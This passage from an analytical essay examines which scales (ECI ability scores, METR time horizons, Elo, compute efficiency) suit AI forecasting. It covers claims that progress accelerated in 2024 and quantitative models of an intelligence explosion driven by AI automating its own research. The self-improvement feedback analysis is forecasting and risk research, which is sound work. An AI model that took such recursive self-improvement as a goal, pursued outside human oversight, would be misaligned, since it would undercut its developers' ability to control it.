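The same data therefore show logarithmic returns in ability and a power law in hours. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same 0.39 units of ability but more hours than the previous increase. If one unit of compute gives a horizon of 1 hour, ten units give 4.2 hours and a hundred give 17.4.

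Each added unit of compute still brings a smaller gain than the one before on both scales. The average gain falls from 0.35 hours per unit over the first nine added units to 0.15 hours over the next 90. The scales would disagree if *k* were above 0.27, because returns in hours would then increase. All the estimates in the table are below that, even the pooled one, which is probably too high.

If compute grows fourfold a year, it alone would double the horizon about every ten months. Fogelson and colleagues' estimate of how slowly errors fall with compute implies a doubling time of three and a quarter years. The two estimates rest on different data, and neither directly measures how the horizon responds to compute. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from Meta's Llama models, which all have an ECI below 130. Larger models trained in the same way might gain more or less on long agent tasks than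 the formula predicts.

With METR's average slope, the odds of completing a task of a given length would grow as compute to the power 0.54. The exponent for Connect Four is almost the same, probably by coincidence, since the range for *k* within model families gives exponents from 0.39 to 0.64.

### Jumps, slowdowns and fractions of the way

Converting scores to a different scale can change which of two advances looks larger. The next table uses Ho and colleagues' ability estimates from the fit that includes older data. These estimates are least reliable for GPT-3. The scores for WinoGrande, an easy language test, are predictions from the ability formula.

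| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 73% | 83% | 93% | 10.2 points | 9.7 points |
| Ability | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Horizon from the formula | 26 sec | 4 min | 156 min | 3.6 min | 152 min |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is slightly smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on WinoGrande, but 1.6 times as large in ability and 42 times as large in minutes. More test results couldn't settle which comparison is right, because all three rows come from the same ability estimates.

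Claims about how far AI has come towards a goal have the same problem. Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a yardstick, and o1-mini is halfway between them on their scale. When they convert the scores to time horizons, GPT-4 is at 3.8 minutes, o1-mini at 30 and GPT-5 at 181, so o1-mini is only 15% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Even changing the success rate used to define a time horizon can change whether a new model is above the trend. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success but on it or slightly below it at 80%.

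### Order, dates and compute

Converting scores from one scale to another can't change which of two models is ahead. The order can change if the tests are different, because a model that leads in mathematics may trail in software repair.

The date when a model first passes a threshold also stays the same if we convert the threshold to the new scale. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a one-hour horizon corresponds to an ability of 2.35, or an ECI of about 143. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model above that level in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, in April 2025. METR directly measured a horizon of 56 minutes on its first suite and 60 on its second for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released two months earlier. The results differ slightly because the tests are different and the fit is imperfect.

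We can therefore express a lead in months on any of these scales. In Epoch's table, the first open-weight model to score above the original GPT-4 was Llama 3.1-405B, which came out 16 months later. A change of scale would not alter this delay, but GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133, so the date when the first open model caught up is quite uncertain.

Expressing differences in months of progress also makes forecasts easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues extended the ability trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon, which gave a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This wide interval covers only 0.66 units of ability, or a little over a year of progress at the trend's pace.

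The compute needed to match an earlier model depends only on which models score the same. If a new model matches an old one using a tenth of the training compute, the reduction is tenfold whether we score the models in ability or in hours. Unlike ability, compute has a natural unit and a true zero, so "ten times less" has a clear meaning.

Two models rarely score exactly the same, though, so comparing them requires a tolerance, which depends on distances along the scale. To measure savings directly, Ho and colleagues grouped models into bands 0.3 units of ability wide and looked for later models in each band that used less compute. The estimated savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. Each band covers a threefold range of time horizons. With the average *k*, a model at the bottom of a band needs only a sixth of the compute of one at the top, even if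 their algorithms are identical.

Short gaps between releases can make the estimates absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

Extrapolating the savings takes further assumptions. Ho and colleagues' main estimate, that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, assumes that better algorithms raise ability equally at every level of compute. They might instead raise *k*. Suppose a new training method raises *k* from 0.168 to 0.20 and brings no advantage at 10^21 operations. It would need about half as much compute to match the old method at 10^23 operations, and less than a quarter as much to match it at 10^25. Developers who measured the saving on small models would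 underestimate it for large ones. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test whether better algorithms raise *k*.

Developers also can't infer from a known compute saving how much capability they would gain by using the saved compute. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a model that is ten times as efficient isn't ten times as capable when it gets the old model's full compute budget. By the fits above, its ability would rise by 0.39 units and its horizon would be 4.2 times as long, so the size of the improvement again depends on the scale.

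### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' ability scores and estimated from the data where the lines meet. They meet in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. By their conversion, the doubling time for time horizons would have fallen from 6.4 months to 3.3. They note that METR's first paper found a similar change, from about seven months to four. In later data, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024.

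Whether progress is speeding up usually depends on the scale, except when the pace changes suddenly. A smooth conversion between scales can straighten a gradual curve, but it can't remove a sudden break, because it stretches the scale by almost the same factor just below the break and just above it. At a horizon of 10 minutes, the ability slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 correspond to 13 and 25 minutes a year, so the pace nearly doubles in minutes as well as in ability.

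The data aren't good enough to show that the break in the trend is abrupt. In Epoch's table, the best score rose by 7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later, then by only 1.5 points in the next 13 months. The slope before the break therefore depends on a few models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* urges caution about ECI estimates from before 2023.

Epoch AI presents the method as a possible early warning that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. In simulations, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Someone who gave an acceleration a 50% chance beforehand should be only about 72% confident after such an alarm, even if the method detected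 every real acceleration. The 2024 break, at 1.95 times the earlier pace, fell just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more thoroughly by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and comparing how well they predicted the following six months. A single straight line did poorly for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit for all three used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

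The result held regardless of how Epoch treated the timing of releases, but it does depend on using a logarithm. If Epoch had used hours instead, steady doubling would already count as acceleration.

Lewis offers another explanation, that the tests changed when the models did. Suppose models' knowledge improves by one unit a year and their reasoning by two, both at a constant pace. If older tests measure mostly knowledge and newer ones mostly reasoning, the combined score will speed up from one unit a year to two as the newer tests take over. A scale built from different tests at different levels could therefore show a break that no smooth conversion could produce.

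As evidence, Lewis points to the newer benchmarks' steeper slopes. If newer models are especially good at what the newer benchmarks measure, they will score much higher than older models on those benchmarks. A fit with only one kind of ability will then give the benchmarks steep slopes and the newer models high abilities.

But Lewis calls this analysis far from conclusive. The newer tests may be better at telling models apart, in which case the fit corrects for their slopes and the ability estimates are right. Or the slopes may look shallow for very easy and very hard benchmarks because most models tested score near the top or bottom on them.

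METR's suite may also combine two different kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are single actions that take people a few seconds, while most of the others need many steps. Because errors compound over many steps, the longer tasks separate models more sharply. Time horizons began to grow faster at about the time models had mastered the short tasks.

METR fits one curve across both kinds of task, so Claude Opus 4.6's results on the shortest tasks affect its estimated 50% horizon. Changing its failures on those tasks to successes lowers the estimate by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper.

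Epoch's fourth measure, built from results on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. We would expect this if the break came from mixing old and new tests, because all the scores come from one benchmark. Epoch attributes the result to WeirdML giving models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break.

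The mathematics index is harder for Lewis to explain. All its tests require mathematical reasoning, so a shift from knowledge to reasoning should have affected it less, yet it also sped up. However, the index still combines older and newer tests, so it doesn't rule out his explanation.

The breaks in the ECI and in horizons support each other less if both measures moved towards reasoning tasks at the same time. People often treat one as confirming the other. For example, *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds that the horizons of recent models double about every 3.5 months, and uses the ECI to check whether METR's choice of tasks might explain this. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may be worth only about three independent pieces of evidence.

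One reply to Lewis is that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units. If that were exactly true, the two breaks should have the same date and size, but Epoch's estimates of the dates differ by six months, and its estimates of the accelerations are 90% and 40%. Noise could explain these differences, since each estimate depends on a few record-setting models. But the more similar the two measures are, the less one can confirm the other.

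Another reply is that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis about their limits. Epoch itself warns that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately trained their models to improve. The evidence for a speed-up in those fields is fairly strong. To show that the speed-up was general, Epoch would need tests in other fields, unchanged since before 2024, that still distinguish between the best models.

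Later claims of acceleration rely on similar scales. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and the benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

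## What kind of scale do arguments about an intelligence explosion need?

Forecasters watch for acceleration partly because AI systems that help with AI research could speed up their own improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity, including machine design, could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers later defended the idea using his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

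A "proportionate" increase is only meaningful on a ratio scale, and ability scores don't provide one. For GPT-5, a 10% gain on the ECI is a 24% gain on Ho and colleagues' original scale.

### Linear gains from exponential inputs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that intelligence could grow fast enough for long enough to explode. Even steady doubling may be too slow, since at one doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years. By contrast, in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

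Thorstad is doubtful partly because he thinks intelligence grows more slowly than the computing capacity behind it. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. He also points out that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

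Chess is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it looks, because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. On the chess trend, multiplying computing power by 33 million would add only about 1,800 points, but the new program's odds against the old one would be about 35,000 to 1. Thorstad would need a reason to equate intelligence with Elo rating rather than playing strength.

Thorstad also writes that if intelligence grows sublinearly in computing capacity, it can grow exponentially only if capacity grows faster than exponentially. This is true if intelligence grows as the logarithm of capacity, but not if it grows as a power of capacity. For example, if capacity doubles every year and intelligence is its square root, intelligence still grows exponentially, doubling every two years.

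He invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to supply a metric that grows exponentially, and METR published a candidate, its time horizons, the following year. But he also asks them to explain why gains on that metric would bring proportional gains in the ability to design AI systems, which a chart of time horizons can't show.

### A chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, and the reaction grows if *k* is above 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. This *k* is a ratio of neutrons to neutrons, so it doesn't depend on a choice of scale. For AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement each improvement leads to, and calculating it requires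 measuring both in the same unit.

Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle", a position he describes but doesn't hold, shows how much the unit matters. Suppose an AI does *w* units of work to improve itself and its performance rises to log *w*. If it reinvests the gain, performance becomes log(*w* + log *w*), and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and base-10 logarithms, the sequence runs 3, 3.0013, 3.0013, so improvement stops almost at once.

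But the sequence adds performance to work, as if one point of performance were worth one unit of work. The same logarithm gives different results under other assumptions. If each point doubled the work the AI could do, performance would run 3, 3.9, 4.2 and level off near 4.3. If each point multiplied the work by ten, performance would run 3, 6, 9, 12 and keep rising.

Yudkowsky expects large returns. He notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 with a fifth of the computing power that Deep Blue had used to reach about 2,700, so better algorithms can more than make up for weaker hardware. As further evidence, he notes that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This comparison works only if the two steps were similar in size, and judging that requires an interval scale of intelligence.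 Yudkowsky concedes that the steps are hard to quantify.

Yudkowsky's simplest illustration doesn't need a scale of intelligence, because computer speed is both the input and the output. If human researchers double computer speeds every 18 months, researchers who run on those computers would take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe these numbers, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. He asks people on all sides to write down the curve they assume between investment and output, so that others can calculate what follows from it.

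### A small model

We can do this for a logarithmic ability score. Let *E* be effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and hold the number of chips fixed, so that *E* rises only through research. Ability is

*x* = *a* ln *E*

Suppose each unit of ability multiplies the speed of research by the same factor, so that the speed is e^(*bx*). Since e^(*b* × *a* ln *E*) equals *E*^(*ab*), effective compute grows at the rate

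d*E*/d*t* = *E*^(*ab*)

If *E* starts at 1, the solution is *E* = (1 + (1 − *ab*)*t*)^(1/(1 − *ab*)), or e^*t* if *ab* is exactly 1. When *ab* is below 1, effective compute grows as a power of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. When *ab* is 1, growth is exponential. When *ab* is above 1, the term 1 + (1 − *ab*)*t* falls to zero at *t* = 1/(*ab* − 1), where *E* becomes infinite.

The table shows how long growth would take, assuming that research at its starting speed doubles effective compute in a year. In the first row, unlike in the others, research speed is proportional to ability (with *a* = 1 and a starting ability of 1).

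| Research speed | *E* grows 10-fold | 1,000-fold | A million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to ability | 3.8 years | 149 years | about 73,000 years |
| e^(*bx*), with *ab* = 0.5 | 4.3 years | 61 years | about 2,000 years |
| e^(*bx*), with *ab* = 1 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| e^(*bx*), with *ab* = 1.5 | 1.4 years | 1.94 years | just under 2 years |

Ability is a logarithm of effective compute in every row. That curve alone isn't enough to predict whether a million-fold increase would take two years or 73,000, because the time also depends on how ability affects research.

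We can measure ability on a different scale without changing the result, as long as we also rewrite the link between ability and research speed. If we use a time horizon, *h* = e^(*cx*), research speed becomes *h*^(*b*/*c*), and substituting for *h* gives *E*^(*ab*) again. Changing the scale but keeping the link is a mistake, because "research speed is proportional to ability" and "research speed is proportional to the time horizon" are different claims. By the rough fit in the previous section, the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62, so research speed proportional to the horizon would give *ab* = 0.62, which is too weak for an explosion. To reach the threshold, research speed would have to triple with each doubling of the horizon.

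### Counting doublings

Economists avoid the ability scale by using *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

The small model assumes that each added unit of *E* takes the same amount of research, so each doubling takes twice as much as the one before and *r* is 1. More generally, if *E* = *Q*^*r*, where *Q* is all the research done so far, then *Q* grows at the rate *Q*^(*r* × *ab*), and the threshold for an explosion is *r* × *ab* = 1. If each doubling of efficiency doubled research speed, for example because a company could then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, *ab* would be 1 and whether an explosion happened would depend only on *r*.

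This helps answer another of Thorstad's arguments, that good ideas become harder to find. He cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. To keep transistor counts doubling every two years, the industry had to increase its research effort about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. But transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, so *r* was about 5. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work than the last.

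The value of *r* still depends on what we count as output. If we measured chips by the playing strength they give a chess program, which grows roughly as compute to the power 0.6, the same history would give an *r* of about 3. If we used Elo, we couldn't calculate *r*, because doubling an Elo rating has no meaning.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates *r* for AI by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have grown steadily. The paper assumes that effort, which includes researchers and the chips used for experiments, triples each year. The table applies that assumption to several estimates of efficiency growth. The sixfold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' ability scores, and the others appear in the paper's survey of the evidence. Pretraining is the main stage of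 training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, another method | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Compute needed for a given ability score | 6 times | 1.6 |
| All stages of training, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

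The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the growth in research effort is also uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

A further problem is that efficiency differs between small and large models, so it isn't a single number. Some algorithms may help only when a developer has enough compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. If compute stays at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 makes capability ten times as large, and raising it further adds nothing. A high *r* measured while compute was growing would then overstate what research could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

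### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. For this to happen, as in the small model, the product of three numbers must exceed 1: the return to research, *r*; the proportional gain in research effort from each unit of capability; and the capability gained from a proportional increase in efficiency.

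They measure capability as e^ECI, so their second and third numbers correspond to *b* and *a*. They take *r* to be 1. Their regression of ECI scores on compute gives a slope of 6.5, so multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 ECI points. The product then exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which puts the product at about 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, it would be about 4% per point.

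Comparing 9% with 15% doesn't depend on the size of an ECI point. If Epoch had made its points half as large, both percentages would be about half as large. Cunningham and colleagues note this in a footnote.

The slope of 6.5 is more doubtful, because it pools models of different ages and may attribute gains from better algorithms to compute. Ho and colleagues' average slope within model families is only about 4 ECI points, which by itself would raise the threshold to 25%. But if compute explains less of the growth in ability, algorithms must explain more. Ho and colleagues used their slope to estimate that efficiency grows sixfold a year rather than threefold, which raises *r* to 1.6 and brings the threshold back to about 15%. Each slope, paired with its estimate of efficiency growth, implies that better algorithms add about 7 ECI points a year. If the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth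 is right, the threshold with the lower slope is about 12%, still above 9%.

The 9% is an average, so the recent figure could be higher. If AI gave engineers no help over the first 8 of the 16 points, the whole fourfold gain came over the last 8, at about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but could become so in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

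### Stronger loops and weaker ones

Some economists expect the feedback to be stronger because it can also run through the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two such loops, in which discoveries in one field help another and extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation that fully automates software research and automates 5% of research in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Cunningham and colleagues, who also include Halperin, leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because those loops work more slowly.

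When several feedback loops add up, growth can be explosive even if returns in any one of them are below 1. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculate that returns as low as 0.68 could be enough for explosive economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* replies that this result depends on a few very large assumptions, including that the spread of new knowledge fully offsets diminishing returns to other inputs.

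Feedback below the threshold could still bring a large, temporary speed-up. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from an Alignment Forum note, with a feedback strength of 0.7 and no increase in compute. In that calculation, the first year after full automation of AI research brings as much progress as 3.5 years at the old pace.

However, AI may speed up only some parts of research. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce bursts of progress that then stall. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell, another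 of Cunningham's co-authors, according to which this waiting could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over all research and development.

AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, only the narrow skills that help with AI research enter the feedback loop, while economic output depends on broader skills. An index weighted towards coding and mathematics might then rise sharply while the economy hardly changed.

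Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will grow as companies add agents and compute, with more of the effort lost or repeated, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Whether that prediction comes true could depend on the scale used to measure progress, since progress that is linear in ability is exponential in time horizons.

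## Which scale best tracks strategically important capability?

A capability is strategically important if it changes the relative power of companies or states, or the dangers they face. AI can do this by winning contests, replacing human labour, speeding up research, or making some serious harm possible for the first time. The natural unit is the odds of winning for contests, hours of paid work for labour, speed relative to research without AI for research, and the chance that a complete attempt succeeds for harm.

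### Winning contests

Elo ratings suit contests because a given rating gap means the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale. How much those odds matter depends on the contest. A lead of 35 points gives the stronger side a 55% chance of winning a game without draws. If the prize goes to whichever side wins most of 101 games, the stronger side gets it 84% of the time, and over 1,001 games it almost always does. Similarly, if a trading firm's program responds slightly better than a rival's to each of thousands of price changes, the firm can be nearly sure of finishing the year ahead.

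Luck reduces the advantage of greater skill. The better player wins less reliably at backgammon than at chess, so the same improvement in play earns fewer Elo points in backgammon. Resources can also outweigh skill. Suppose the odds of winning a commercial contest equal the ratio of the two sides' playing strengths times the ratio of their budgets. A side with twice its rival's strength, which is a lead of 120 Elo points, but a third of its budget would win only 40% of the time.

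Defence matters most when one side can keep trying. An attacker who succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. If the defender uses AI to find and repair weaknesses, cutting the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 26%. A scale that measures only the attacker's capability would not show this change.

Existing Elo ratings for language models come from much tamer contests, in which users pick the better of two answers. Stanford HAI (2026) lists Anthropic's best score on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026 as 1,503, OpenAI's as 1,481 and that of the Chinese company DeepSeek as 1,424. By the Elo formula, users would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's 61% of the time. Because the leaders are so close, Stanford HAI sees competition moving to cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

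Votes on single answers are weak evidence of how models would perform in open-ended competition. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes some odd experiments meant to fill this gap. AI models run simulated vending machines, organise live events in an "AI Village", and manage a real café and a real shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with these complex, real-world tasks.

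An Elo scale needs many results between competitors in the same game, more than a handful of experiments can supply. Profit would be an easier score to collect, and it has a true zero, but a café's profit, for example, also depends on its location and rent. For now, nobody can convert a 20-point lead on Arena into an advantage in business, let alone in a conflict between states.

### Replacing labour

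A time horizon is measured in hours of skilled work, so it seems like the right scale for labour. We can compare it with METR's measurements of how much time AI saved people. METR (2026) ran two trials in which experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

| Trial | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
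|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Between early and late 2025, the longest horizons on METR's newer suite rose from about one hour to more than five. If we take the estimates for the first trial and the returning developers at face value, tasks with AI went from 1.19 times to 0.82 times their normal length, so the speed of AI-assisted work relative to unassisted work rose by about 45%. A fivefold gain in horizon accompanied a far smaller gain in speed, and the smaller gain is itself uncertain because both intervals from the second trial include zero.

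METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, which are the tasks where a long horizon should help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so their recorded times were unreliable.

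A reanalysis of METR's data found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who benefited most.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made respondents three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected value to rise less than speed, and one likely reason is that people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial involved different people, but METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

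A third approach is to count what programmers produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would already be using AI. The table shows developers' output after they adopted successive generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

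| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI's measured effect on productivity depends on what is counted, and lines of code suggest a far larger gain than the 30% rise in releases. The often-quoted comparison between that 30% and a 180% rise in commits is slightly unfair, though, because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for those agents because they can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is still much more than releases.

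Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, merge it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. To see how strong this effect is, suppose AI output *A* and human effort *H* count equally in a standard production formula with that elasticity:

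*Y* = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1 and *H* stays fixed, doubling *A* raises output *Y* by 21%, and a tenfold increase raises it by just under 26%. Output never rises by more than 26%, however large *A* becomes. Output can therefore have a ceiling even when the capability scale has none, unless AI also takes over the human stages. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights give a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1.

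In app stores, the gains shrink further between making software and having people use it. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, sharply in Apple's and Chrome's, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

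Horizons can still help forecast what AI could do if firms reorganised their work around it. But METR's Thomas Kwa notes that converting a horizon into a speed-up requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and coding by hand. Measuring this takes screen recordings or detailed logs, which a benchmark doesn't provide. The conversion would also differ between jobs. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

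### Speeding up research

For research, the ideal measure is how much longer the same advance would have taken without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside AI companies. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from firms with an interest in the answer.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.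 More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none reached AL5.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index records who does the work, not how fast research goes. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none. If everything else stayed the same, research would be 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, staff would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast.

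The jump from 1% to 26% is also easy to misread, because the index measures the share of work above a fixed line. Suppose the amount Claude can do alone varies across tasks along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up by the same amount every six months. If one such step raises the share above the AL4 line from 1% to 26%, the next would raise it to about 85%, and the one after that to nearly 100%. The gains of 25, 59 and 15 points would look like acceleration followed by stagnation, even though Claude had improved steadily.

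Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. It says other companies could reproduce the method with outside validation (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Mint also reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. That number can rise without limit, but it measures an input, and agents that duplicate each other's work raise it as much as useful ones do.

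Anthropic's own figures for September showed no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. This is compatible with an index of 26%, which implies little speedup. The evidence changed within weeks. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, explains that METR's estimate of a doubled pace, mentioned earlier, applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025. A few days before METR published the estimate, Anthropic had said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

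METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data, but outsiders can't check the result because, as *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes, the study relies on unpublished data. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration of late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Some sceptics, cited in *Iron Makes Iron*, reply that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its capabilities. Both claims could be true, since a company can spend the extra money on experiments rather than on larger training runs. In that case, AI would account for less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

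METR has questioned Anthropic's evidence before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found the section on automated research inadequately supported. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR also objected that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

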